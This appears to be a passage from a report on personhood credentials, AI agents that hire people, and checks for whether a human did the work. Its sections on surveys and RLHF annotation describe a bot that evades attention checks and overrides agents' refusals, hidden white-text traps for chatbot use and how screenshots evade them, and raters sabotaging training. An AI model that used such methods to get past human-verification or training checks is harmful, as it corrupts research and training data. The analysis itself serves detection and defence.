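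One cryptographic approach is meant to make sharing a credential dangerous for its owner. In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya described credentials built so that sharing one means sharing all of them, or revealing some other valuable secret. If the secret behind a worker's personhood credential also opened their bank account, they would hesitate to give it to a stranger. But a thief who obtained the secret would get everything it protects. People with empty bank accounts, who have the most reason to accept $36 a day, would risk the least. An owner could also keep the secret and approve the operator's logins one at a time. Idena's stake instead made buyers distrust sellers, and operators responded by taking the keys from the start.

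Penalties raise the minimum rent an account owner should accept. If a platform catches a rented account with probability p on any given day, and being caught costs the owner L dollars, the owner should refuse a daily rent below p × L. A $36 daily rent stays attractive until L reaches $3,600 if the daily chance of detection is 1%, or $360 if it is 10%, so raising the chance of detection tenfold has the same effect as raising the owner's loss tenfold.

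The *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (IC3, 2026), which several governments issued in July, lists signs that platforms can look for, including many accounts at one network address, one account that appears at several addresses in quick succession, a bank account in another name, and unnaturally long working hours. An operator can avoid the long hours by running the agent for eight hours a day instead of 24, but that would cut the highest rent the operator can afford from $108 to $36. A platform can check network addresses and account names only by collecting information that anonymous credentials are supposed to hide.

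Courts can impose heavier penalties than platforms. Phagnasay's forfeiture order was almost 200 times what he had earned. Travis, who was in the US Army at the time, got 12 months in prison, and Kejia Wang got nine years. Such sentences may deter Americans, but they are little threat to an owner in a country that won't prosecute or extradite.

The alert also calls for in-person interviews, but these are expensive for a $2 review, and the alert warns that some stand-ins now meet clients in person.

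### Open helpers and coerced lenders

Letting someone else use an account is sometimes legitimate. British delivery riders have long been able to send a substitute, and in 2023 the UK Supreme Court relied partly on that right when it ruled that Deliveroo riders were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of union rights. A company that benefits from such a ruling has a reason to allow substitutes, whom a face check would block.

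A freelancer might tell a client that an AI assistant will do the job and that the freelancer will check the result and accept responsibility for mistakes. The platform's records could look identical to those of a rented account, since in both cases an agent does the work while the owner is absent. Ohlhaver and colleagues found the same problem in Idena, where cooperative and exploitative pools could leave the same transactions. They distinguish the two by what members know, what they control, and whether they can hold the operator to account. Porcelli's Clear Human Web avoids the problem because it doesn't promise that a human is present.

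A labor platform could let owners register their agents and require a person's presence only for jobs whose clients ask for it. Clients would probably pay less for work they know an agent did. If the rate falls from $5 to $2 an hour, an owner who discloses the agent makes $12 in eight hours after its costs, while one who hides it makes $36. Registration therefore needs a penalty for concealment, or honest owners will earn less by registering.

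Other people lend their accounts because they are afraid, in debt or too young to refuse. An Idena pool operator in Egypt posted a video that showed children taking part. The researchers could not tell whether the children were paid or thought they were playing a game. The FBI says North Korean operators have threatened violence to get money after companies discovered their schemes. Fining or banning a coerced account owner adds to the harm, and might give the person making the threats another way to control the owner. A liveness check doesn't help if the person making the threats is standing behind the camera.

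Some online voting systems are designed to protect voters from coercion by giving them, in a private booth, a real credential and fakes that look the same. A voter can hand a fake to anyone who demands their vote. This works because the coercer can't see whether the vote counted. The same defense would not work for long in a labor market, because a coercer would soon notice that no wages were arriving.

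A more promising approach is to let workers replace a credential by returning to the issuer, proving who they are and cancelling the old one. Nobody could then hold a worker's credential permanently against their will. Buying credentials would also be less attractive, since the seller could cancel them the next day. But the issuer has to be close enough to visit, and somebody who forced a worker to give up one credential may demand the replacement too.

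## The person behind an agent that hires or works

A freelancer who openly lets an AI agent do the job does not deceive anyone by being absent. The client needs to know that the freelancer authorized the agent and will answer for what it does.

An agent has authority when its principal has approved its act within stated limits, and the principal need not be present when it acts. Someone who is present may still lack authority, as when an employee at the office computer orders work that the employer never approved.

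The person who authorized an act is also not always the one who can be held answerable for it. An anonymous person may have approved every detail of a job but be impossible to find when the worker wants to be paid, while a well-known company that is easy to find may deny that it approved anything.

### How an agent hires through RentAHuman

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and a cofounder, Patricia Tani, launched RentAHuman in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Agents can reach the marketplace through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a service. They can also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting AI systems to outside tools. RentAHuman sums up the process as "Prompt. Proof. Payment." In more detail:

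1. The agent searches the profiles, or posts a task with a place, a budget and the proof it wants back.
2. People apply. The agent or its user picks one, after looking at whether the applicant's profile is verified.
3. The requester pays into escrow, an account that the requester can't simply empty and the worker can't yet draw on.
4. The worker does the job and sends evidence, typically a photo.
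5. Once the requester approves the evidence, the platform releases the money.

Requesters can fund the escrow by card or with digital tokens worth one dollar each, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*. Once the money is in escrow, the worker doesn't have to trust that a stranger has it. But the requester still judges the evidence, and someone who does the task while applying isn't protected, because no money is in escrow yet. A cardholder who never authorized the agent might also dispute the charge.

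RentAHuman's documents differ on whether an agent needs a person behind it. According to its instructions for agents, posting a task requires a linked operator account. To link the account, the agent generates a code that its operator types into the website. But according to the setup guide for RentAHuman's MCP server, an agent can register itself. Both could be true if self-registered agents can browse profiles but not post. Each agent also has an identifier derived from a cryptographic key, which lets others recognize the same agent later but doesn't reveal who owns it.

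### Many profiles, few jobs

The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that Liteplo claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours of the launch. On the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, he claimed 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Growth then slowed sharply. According to JURIST, the platform claimed 776,000 sign-ups in July. Its December figure of 787,000 profiles is only about 1.4% higher.

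There were far fewer jobs than workers. When Mehta and Deshkumar collected their 303 listings on February 20, the homepage advertised "12,049 total bounties" (the site calls a paid task a bounty). The listings offered exactly 12,049 places for workers, so the homepage total apparently counted places, not listings. One listing for 500 people to follow a social media account adds 500. With 539,000 registered workers at the time, there were about 45 for each place and almost 1,800 for each listing.

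By the end of May, YeckehZaare could find 980 listings on RentAHuman, but more than half of all the listings in the sample were already cancelled. Two smaller rivals had one listing between them. When YeckehZaare checked again in August, one rival had no open listings and the other had four.

*Wired* reporter Reece Rogers offered his services on RentAHuman and had earned nothing after two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He first asked for $5 an hour and heard from no agents. He then applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and got no answer. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him.

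One of the two researchers, Mehta or Deshkumar, also tried a task, following an Instagram page as the listing asked and sending a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. These experiences show that a requester can get the work before owing anything for it, but two people's experiences from the site's first weeks are too few to tell how often workers go unpaid.

### What the listings offered

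Channels meant for software accounted for 99 listings, or 32.7%, with 47 posted through MCP and 52 through the API. Mehta and Deshkumar call this share a lower bound because an agent can also post through an ordinary browser. But it could also overstate the share posted by AI agents, since a person can use an API key by hand. The software share was highest in the launch week and fell to 24.3% afterward.

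The timing suggests that programs posted many of the 99 tasks. About 42% of them appeared within a minute of the previous one, compared with 17% of tasks posted through the website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 tasks, with a median gap of 28 seconds. A person could still have chosen all 20 and told a program to post them.

The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. More than a third of the listings paid under $10. Requesters wanted people to photograph places, make deliveries, or phone organizations to check facts. One account, apparently a coding assistant's, posted seven software and design jobs, and another offered $90 for a robot body design.

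Some listings sought help with fraud, impersonation or fake social media activity. Seven simple rules, based on things like wording and price, would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers considered only one of the 52 harmless. They wrote the rules after labeling the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Fraudulent tasks also came through the ordinary website, so a worker who learns that the requester is human has little reason to feel safer.

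### A signed permission for an agent

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for a person to give an agent limited authority that others can check. It extends OpenID Connect, the system behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", in which a provider (here Google) confirms to other websites who a user is. For the retailer that wants 500 kettle reviews, it could work like this:

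1. The retailer's purchasing manager logs in to the provider, which issues a signed ID token with information about the manager.
2. The manager registers the purchasing agent with the provider. The agent gets its own ID token, which can list what it can and can't do.
3. The manager signs a delegation token. It contains hashes of both ID tokens, the agent's permissions, an expiry date, and an address for checking whether the manager has withdrawn the permission.
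4. The agent sends the tokens to the freelance platform together with the job.
5. The platform checks the signatures, the dates and the limits before it accepts the job.

The permission might allow the agent to commission kettle reviews for at most $1,000 before the end of June. The hashes prevent anyone from attaching the permission to a different agent or manager without invalidating the signature. The platform can check the permission even when the manager is unavailable.

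The platform learns that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed. The provider may learn more than the manager would like, because it can see which services the agent deals with. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the user, or using credentials that the user holds and can reveal only in part. But if the platform has only a pseudonym, it can't tell an unpaid worker the user's name.

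The manager's login also doesn't prove that the retailer lets this manager spend $1,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks an agent against the same record of permissions that an organization keeps for its employees. The protocol also reserves money before the agent can commit to anything. Without that step, an agent with $1,000 left could post two $600 jobs at the same moment and owe $1,200, because each job would be checked against the full $1,000.

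Software can enforce only limits it can check. South and colleagues warn against relying on an agent to interpret instructions in everyday language, because the words may be ambiguous and an attacker may trick the model into ignoring them. They suggest that a language model turn the instructions into formal rules, which the user then reviews. This works well for limits on money, files and accounts, such as a $1,000 spending cap, but a rule to commission only honest reviews is hard to enforce.

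An agent can ask its user for approval before doing anything unusual or risky. GetterDone, another marketplace where agents hire people, requires the user to confirm every paid action and enforces spending limits on its own servers. When requests are frequent, users start approving them without reading, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that Token, a security company, has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. If a user has to touch a sensor to approve a job, the approval also proves that the user is present, but only at that moment.

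### What other proofs reveal

Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, identifies the operator of an agent's software. Any program can copy the label that a well-known agent sends to websites, so the operator signs the agent's requests with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Checking the signature shows which company's agent is visiting a website, but not which user sent it. If an AI company runs agents for a million customers, a worker who knows only the company's name doesn't know who ordered the job.

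World starts from the person instead. According to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026), World launched tools for banks in October 2026 that combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents. If an agent's credential works like an ordinary World ID, the other party can tell that an enrolled person is behind the agent and recognize that person's other agents on the same site. This could stop one person from collecting a new-customer discount with fifty agents. The credential wouldn't reveal the person's name or whether they approved this particular job.

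Payment mandates are narrower. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as *Provable Authority* describes it, the user authorizes the agent with a signed mandate tied to a hash of the transaction's contents. If the agent changes the price, the hash no longer matches. Lan and colleagues have proposed an addition that makes each mandate single-use, so that nobody can present a $25 mandate three times and collect $75. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies agents to merchants, and a protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe standardizes how agents check out.

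Mandates work better for buying goods with a fixed price and description, such as a kettle, than for hiring labor. A buyer of labor often has to decide after the job whether the work is good enough, and a mandate signed beforehand can't settle that.

| Proof | What the other side learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation token | Who authorized which agent, within what limits | Whether that person can pay |
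| World ID behind an agent | An enrolled person is behind the agent | The person's name; whether they approved the job |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Which operator's software sent the request | Which user it acts for |
| Payment mandate | The user approved this payment on these terms | Whether the user will accept the work |
| Funded escrow | The money is there | Who supplied it; whether they will release it |

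A platform can combine proof of personhood with escrow and delegation tokens. A worker might reasonably accept a job from an agent with a funded escrow and a delegation token from a registered company, but refuse one from an agent with only a World ID.

### When agents hire agents

The principal becomes harder to identify when one agent passes work to another. A kettle reviewer who checks the token of the agent that hired them finds the review company, not the retailer. If the review company's agent had hired the reviewer through two more agents, and none of them had passed on who they were working for, the reviewer might find only an account with a made-up name.

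South and colleagues suggest that agents pass on their limits when they delegate work. Suppose an agent, Alice, asks another agent, Bob, for help. Bob translates Alice's limits into exact permissions on its own systems and sends them back for Alice or Alice's user to approve. Bob then keeps a record of what it did. The arrangement depends on Bob's operator, since Alice's user has no control over Bob's systems.

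Copying a spending limit to other agents also multiplies it. If the retailer's agent may spend $1,000 and gives the same permission to five other agents, those five could spend $5,000 in total. The retailer's agent could instead give each of them $200, but then an agent that finds good reviewers couldn't use money that another agent doesn't need. To share one budget, all five would have to check a common record before each purchase.

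The necessary standards are at an early stage. *VCAP* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, lists what is missing, including a standard way for agents to request work, hold payment in escrow and prove delivery. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2 of 13 standards written specifically for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain had become final, although developers sometimes use draft standards.

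Workers don't always need to know the whole chain to get paid. A plasterer hired by a building firm usually bills the firm, not the homeowner. Likewise, a reviewer needs one solvent party that has agreed to pay, and the review company may have good reasons to keep its client's name private. Knowing the whole chain matters more if the work harms somebody, because the principal at the top may be the only one who knew what the work was for.

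### Who owes the worker

On Human Pages, a rival of RentAHuman, agents can search for workers who have been verified as human, according to Glama's *mcp-humanpages*. Agents can choose to add trust badges to their own profiles, but the badges don't affect what the agents can do.

A buyer who pays for human work has good reason to check that the worker is human. But if the check fails, the buyer can withhold any money still in escrow, while a worker has usually already given up the time. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that platforms require agents to be labeled and stop requesters from closing a task that people have applied for unless they pay or formally reject the applicants. The rule about closing tasks would probably help workers more, because labeling agents doesn't ensure that workers are paid.

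Suppose a worker thinks an anonymous agent offering $25 for a job has a 60% chance of paying. The offer is then worth $15 on average. An $18 job from a client who pays 95% of the time is worth $17.10, so the worker should prefer it, whether a person or a program posted it.

If payment doesn't arrive, the worker has to find out who made the contract. The JURIST commentary lists the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, and the platform as candidates. Agency law, which developed for human representatives, offers some help. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an act can bind a principal if an outsider reasonably believed the principal had authorized it, even if the principal hadn't.

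The purchasing agent promised $2,000 when the retailer's limit was $1,000. If the platform showed only the retailer's name, the review company might have a claim to the full $2,000. If the company had seen a delegation token with a $1,000 limit, it would be much harder to argue that it reasonably believed the agent could promise more. A signed limit therefore protects the principal as well as the other side.

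South and colleagues caution that courts may not apply these doctrines to AI agents in the same way. They give one encouraging example, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. But the customer in that case knew which airline to complain about, while a worker on RentAHuman may know only the hirer's display name.

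Even a real name may not help a worker collect a $25 debt, since the court fee alone can be higher. For small jobs, money in escrow and a fair way to settle disputes would usually help the worker more than the right to sue. Identity matters more when the loss exceeds the fee, for example if a worker is hurt on the job or becomes involved in a crime.

### When the worker does harm unknowingly

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines what happens under UK law when an AI agent hires people whose combined work amounts to a crime. The law has long dealt with people who use others as unwitting tools. In an old English case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not, because she didn't know about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent.

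A worker who carries out an innocent-looking errand for an AI agent may be in the same position as the wife, but it is hard to find anyone in the position of Saunders. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and organize its meetings. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee it, and the law doesn't treat the agent as someone who can be guilty. The workers are guilty only if they knew enough about the scheme.

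Krook considers five scenarios, each involving a user, an AI agent, a developer and a worker. Only one of the 20 combinations of scenario and party has clear liability, that of a user who sets out to commit a crime. This count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is, because five of the 20 combinations concern the agent, which can't be liable, and the law may need only one guilty person per crime. The count also doesn't show how often each scenario would occur.

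The gap is most serious when nobody can identify the user. Without the user's instructions, a prosecutor can't tell whether the agent followed a criminal plan or departed from a legal one. Krook points out that the worker may then be the only person the police can find, which gives them a reason to try to hold the worker responsible. A platform that checks the identity of its workers but not its requesters makes this more likely.

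One of Krook's proposed reforms would make users liable for harm their agents cause, even when the users aren't at fault. It is modeled on the UK's Animals Act 1971, which holds keepers of dangerous animals liable in the same way. Krook also wants workers to take reasonable care when an agent's request looks suspicious, and to be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge.

The proposal for workers burdens the people who see the least of the plan. The JURIST commentary describes how an agent could have somebody watched by splitting the job into small errands for different workers, each of whom reports one ordinary fact. Even a careful worker could find nothing wrong with such an errand. The agent's user is in a better position to prevent the harm, but a rule that makes users pay works only if somebody can find them.

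If the user behind an agent had to present an anonymous personhood credential, the platform could ban that person, whichever agent they used next. But a victim couldn't sue someone known only by a nullifier. A court order to both the platform and the issuer wouldn't help, because they can't trace the holder even by working together.

A platform could require a deposit from anonymous requesters instead. A $50 deposit would cover two workers' pay at RentAHuman's median, but not medical treatment for a worker who breaks a leg. Cryptographers have designed anonymous signatures that a chosen authority can trace to the signer, for example after a court order. The requester would be anonymous to the platform and the worker, but would have to trust the authority not to trace people without good reason. Personhood credentials are meant to make that trust unnecessary.

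Much of this conflict disappears when the principal is a company. A company can't have a personhood credential, and its name and registration number are usually public. Requiring its agents to show both would give workers and victims somebody to sue and reveal little about anyone's private life. The requirement would be harder on an individual who uses an agent to hire someone for a private errand, such as picking up medicine, and may not want the worker to know their name.

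## Showing that a person did the work

When a client orders human work, a kettle reviewer can pass every check described so far and still paste in a chatbot's answer, because those checks establish that the reviewer is a real person but don't show who wrote the review.

Whether work counts as a person's own depends on what the buyer is paying the person to do, not only on the tools used. A spell checker is fine for writing a kettle review but would ruin a study of how people spell.

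Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, treats who a participant is and whether a person wrote the answers as separate problems. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, lists bank-grade ID verification, a check for bots and a check for answers written by a language model.

### Where a model's answer is worthless

Many clients who order a product description care only whether it is good, but survey researchers and AI companies often need to know that a person produced the answer.

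AI companies pay people to rate their models' answers as part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains, annotators rank several possible answers, and the company combines their rankings. It then trains a second model to predict the rankings and adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher.

An annotator who lets a chatbot choose gives the company the preferences of a product much like the one it is trying to improve. The company could have run the chatbot itself for far less than the annotator's wage. Survey researchers have the same problem, since they could also ask a model directly. In both cases the payment is wasted unless a person answers, so the demand for human answers is clearest in this market. It is also hard to check whether a person answered, because an opinion has no correct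 answer to compare it with.

### Crowd workers with a chatbot open

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives the best-known early estimate of how many online workers use AI to do their tasks. The researchers repeated a text summarization task on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. From keystroke records and a program trained to recognize AI-generated text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Chatbots are very good at summarizing, and the researchers warned that other tasks might give different results.

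A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when they had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use one, and making it harder by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. But workers who were asked not to use AI wrote worse summaries, with fewer of the essential keywords.

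In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran something closer to an ordinary survey. In July and August 2025, they asked 250 people in the US about drones and privacy, paying $1.25 for five minutes. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk.

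The researchers had no independent way to confirm who had used AI. Some of the MTurk "participants" may also have been run by the same operation, since 40.8% had closely related network addresses. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell MTurk worker IDs, a version of the account trade discussed earlier.

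Including the suspected AI answers would have changed the survey's findings. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, 11.1% of the suspected AI users wanted it deleted, compared with 29.6% of the other participants. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI. In a separate survey of about 800 people on Prolific, reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a third said they had used AI at least sometimes to answer open-ended questions. Both results can be true, because someone who sometimes uses AI may not have used it in a particular survey. For the same reason, the one-third figure doesn't measure the share of answers that AI writes.

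### Software that takes the survey alone

In those studies a person was still at the keyboard, but software can also complete a whole survey on its own. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that gives a language model an invented age, income, education and home state, and records its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them. The program waits as long as a person would need to read each question, moves the mouse, and types one key at a time, with typos and corrections.

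Westwood ran the program 300 times, with a new persona each time, on 20 questions meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN. On one question, where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, the program always typed 17.

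Westwood's main experiments used o4-mini, which newer models have far surpassed. Xu and Malkin found that browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for people. Westwood's instructions were enough to override that kind of behavior, so a survey company can't rely on it when somebody wants to cheat.

Westwood calculated that adding 10 to 52 programmed respondents to each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign would have changed which candidate was ahead. The polls had an average of 1,599 respondents.

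In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a panel, where the company tracks each account's devices and behavior over time. They distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey from a link its user supplies, and an agent that participates in a panel without human involvement. Westwood demonstrated the second and did not test the third. The distinction is useful, although an operator who rents an established account also gets its history.

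The largest measurement so far suggests that such agents are rare. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and flagged 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk as coming from agents, and at most 1% elsewhere. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of older kinds of bots, because their quality was poor and real AI agents gave better answers than people on nearly all measures.

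According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, and Prolific employee Andrew Gordon led the research. Gordon also co-wrote the reply to Westwood. In validation, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, and Westwood points out that outsiders can't test the tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, who are probably more reliable than average.

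*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports a less reassuring result: 6% to 41% of participants failed AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. But 2.4% of people tested in person also failed, so if the tests catch every agent, about 4% of participants on the best platform were agents. The two studies used different tests and samples, so neither range shows how common agents are overall. Both suggest that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

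### People paid to train AI

The evidence from AI training work is less systematic. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one admitted using it. Mercor, which supplies such workers, bans the use of language models in its contracts and removes anyone it catches using them. Futurism reports that Mercor also requires time-tracking software and has caught contractors using AI to rate AI answers. These accounts don't establish how common such AI use is.

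According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers should not use AI detectors because the detectors are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell a suspect which signs they found.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that the research team caught an annotator using a language model in a pilot, and then added hidden instructions to its guidelines in white text on a white background. An annotator who copied the whole task into a chatbot would also copy these instructions, and the chatbot's response to them could reveal that the annotator had used it. An annotator could avoid detection by giving the chatbot a screenshot instead, since the white text would not show up in it.

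Routine quality measures may not reveal the problem either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted preference labels in training data. Corrupting between one-sixth and one-third of the labels was enough to halve the training signal, yet the standard measure of accuracy hardly changed. Chatbot labels would not be random errors, so they might do less damage than Wu's, but they could be just as hard to spot.

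A rating can also be useless even if a person gave it. Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training. Honest raters can be unreliable too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having a real opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

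### A premium for human work

Outside surveys and AI training, a buyer may want human work even if a model's output is just as good. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) use the term "human-provenance premium" for the extra amount such a buyer pays. They expect AI to make routine office and creative work cheap, with most of the gains going to the owners of AI systems. They also expect a smaller group of workers to earn more because they are verifiably human.

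They describe three kinds of labor that could command the premium:

- Relational presence labor, such as therapy, care or tutoring, where the client pays for the attention of another person. The difficulty is checking whether that person took a meaningful part.
- Aesthetic provenance labor, such as handmade pottery, where the buyer values an object because of who made it and how. Fakes are the main threat.
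- Accountability labor, such as law, medicine or engineering, where the client pays for somebody who will answer for mistakes. A firm might pay a professional to accept the blame for work that the professional had little to do with.

McGurk and Khachaturov reject a simple division between human-made and machine-made work because most future work will probably mix human and AI effort. Work meets their standard, "constitutive human presence", if a person's judgment, attention, accountability, authorship or participation is part of what the buyer is paying for, and not incidental to the result. A novelist who uses AI to format a manuscript easily meets the standard, but one who only puts their name on a generated manuscript does not.

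They use a simple model to show when a "human-made" label is believable. Let π be the premium, c_H the cost to an honest worker of documenting human origin, and c_A the cost of claiming it falsely, including the risk of penalties. The label works if

c_A > π > c_H.

Suppose buyers pay $2 for a review they believe a person wrote and 20 cents for one they know is synthetic, a premium of $1.80. If documenting their work costs honest reviewers 30 cents, they will do it to earn the premium. If a platform catches 5% of false claims and each one caught costs the cheat $20, the expected penalty is $1 per claim, which is less than the premium, so lying is profitable. Catching 10% would raise the expected penalty to $2, enough to make lying unprofitable.

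A personhood credential does little to raise c_A for someone who pastes in AI text, because that person already qualifies for one. McGurk and Khachaturov also expect the premium to rise as synthetic work spreads, and faking to get easier as imitations improve. Both changes make lying more attractive, so the label can fail in the markets where it is most valuable.

They treat verification as infrastructure for workers, and not merely a label for wealthy consumers, because whoever controls it could keep the premium. They set five requirements:

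1. Records should cover the process of the work as well as the finished content.
2. For mixed work, they should state who was the author, who reviewed it, who is accountable and who dealt with the client, and which stages AI performed.
3. Verification should confirm a person's role without continuous monitoring.
4. Workers should be able to take their records from one platform to another.
5. Independent audits should examine any system that scores how human a worker seems, including whose interests its criteria serve.

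The first and third requirements conflict, since the most convincing record of a process is a complete one. McGurk and Khachaturov propose keeping only the minimum needed for each claim, but they don't specify how much that is. For the fourth requirement, the law review article *The OnlyFans Economy* proposes a public alternative to private control, with the Library of Congress acting as a "digital notary" for authenticity.

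### What buyers actually pay

Most of the evidence for the premium comes from art and crafts. McGurk and Khachaturov cite experiments in which a "handmade" label made people value a product more, and others in which people valued the same picture more when they believed a person had made it. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* describes 16 experiments in which readers consistently rated creative writing lower when it was labeled as AI-generated.

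Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas had people bid for physical art prints, telling them how much AI had contributed. According to McGurk and Khachaturov, bids fell sharply with even minimal AI involvement, as if AI had contaminated the work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas reports that being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one.

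The auction is better evidence than a questionnaire because bidders might actually have to pay. But the 44% measures how much exclusivity adds to the value of human-made art, and a translated manual or a product review isn't worth more for being the only copy.

Other results are less favorable. Porter (2025) reports in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* that Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College found that many consumers who value human labor seem unwilling to pay for it. In art experiments described in Nautilus, the gap in value between human and AI work was smaller when participants did not compare the two directly. Shoppers may therefore care more about the difference when they see both side by side.

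McGurk and Khachaturov concede much of this. They think human labels have an established effect only in limited areas, and that a decline in mid-level office work is plausible but hasn't been directly shown. Nobody has shown systematically that demand for human work rises with its price, as it can for luxury goods, or that better verification gives workers more bargaining power. They also acknowledge that factories mostly lowered the earnings of the artisans they competed with, and that a premium market might support few workers.

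### Evidence of who did the work

To check whether a person did the work, a buyer can examine the finished text, a record attached to the file or a record of the work process, supervise the work directly, or rely on the worker's word.

**AI-text detection** shows only that a text resembles what models write. People can write that way too, and programs can imitate human errors. Westwood's program made its invented respondents misspell more words when they had less education. Short texts are especially hard to judge. Where cheating is rare, even a good detector would wrongly flag many people. If it caught 95% of AI answers and wrongly flagged 5% of human ones, 38% of the people it flagged would be innocent at the 8% rate of AI use that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific, compared with 1% at the much higher MTurk rate. Detection also can't check raters who only click a choice such as "answer B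 is better", because they leave no text to analyze.

**Content records** document a file's history. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A C2PA record can list edits and any use of AI, and its cryptographic link to the file reveals later tampering. This is useful for a photograph if the camera and editing software both support the standard. But somebody can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it into a word processor, which would accurately record that the text came from a keyboard. More broadly, McGurk and Khachaturov point out that a content record doesn't establish what part a person played in the work.

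**Process records**, such as keystrokes and paste events, show how text entered a form. Xu and Malkin used them to flag suspected AI use. These records reveal careless cheating but miss anyone who retypes a model's answer, and Westwood's program produces plausible keystrokes by itself. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste on MTurk, 13.7% of responses arrived without keystroke data, possibly because participants had tampered with the page. Fast completion was a poor sign of AI use, since suspected AI users took longer than the others (a median of 606 seconds versus 372). Detailed recording is also a form of workplace surveillance.

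**Supervision** gives the strongest evidence. If someone writes in a room with an observer and no other devices, the words are almost certainly theirs. But no client will pay an observer to watch a reviewer use a kettle for a week, and people may behave differently when observed. In Xu and Malkin's in-person pilot with 88 students, nobody browsed other websites during the survey, though online participants often do. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) suggest a cheaper filter, recruiting many people for a first study and inviting back only those who gave good data. A worker who passes the first stage could still use AI in the second.

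A small supervised group can also help estimate AI use in a large unsupervised one. Suppose the share of answers asking for drone data to be deleted is 30% in the supervised group, 11% when AI writes the answers, and 20% in the unsupervised online group. If the groups are otherwise alike, about half of the online answers came from AI, because (30 − 20) / (30 − 11) is about 0.53. The buyer learns that the data is unreliable without accusing any particular worker.

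**Signed statements** of who did what are cheap and can describe mixed work, which the other methods handle badly. A signature proves only that the worker made the claim. Five of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants triggered the copying and pasting flags, yet all five denied using AI. A false statement gives the client grounds to withhold payment or sue, which raises c_A if the client can discover the lie. Random audits could help the client do so, for example by asking a translator to explain a few word choices on a call.

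### A translator and a rater

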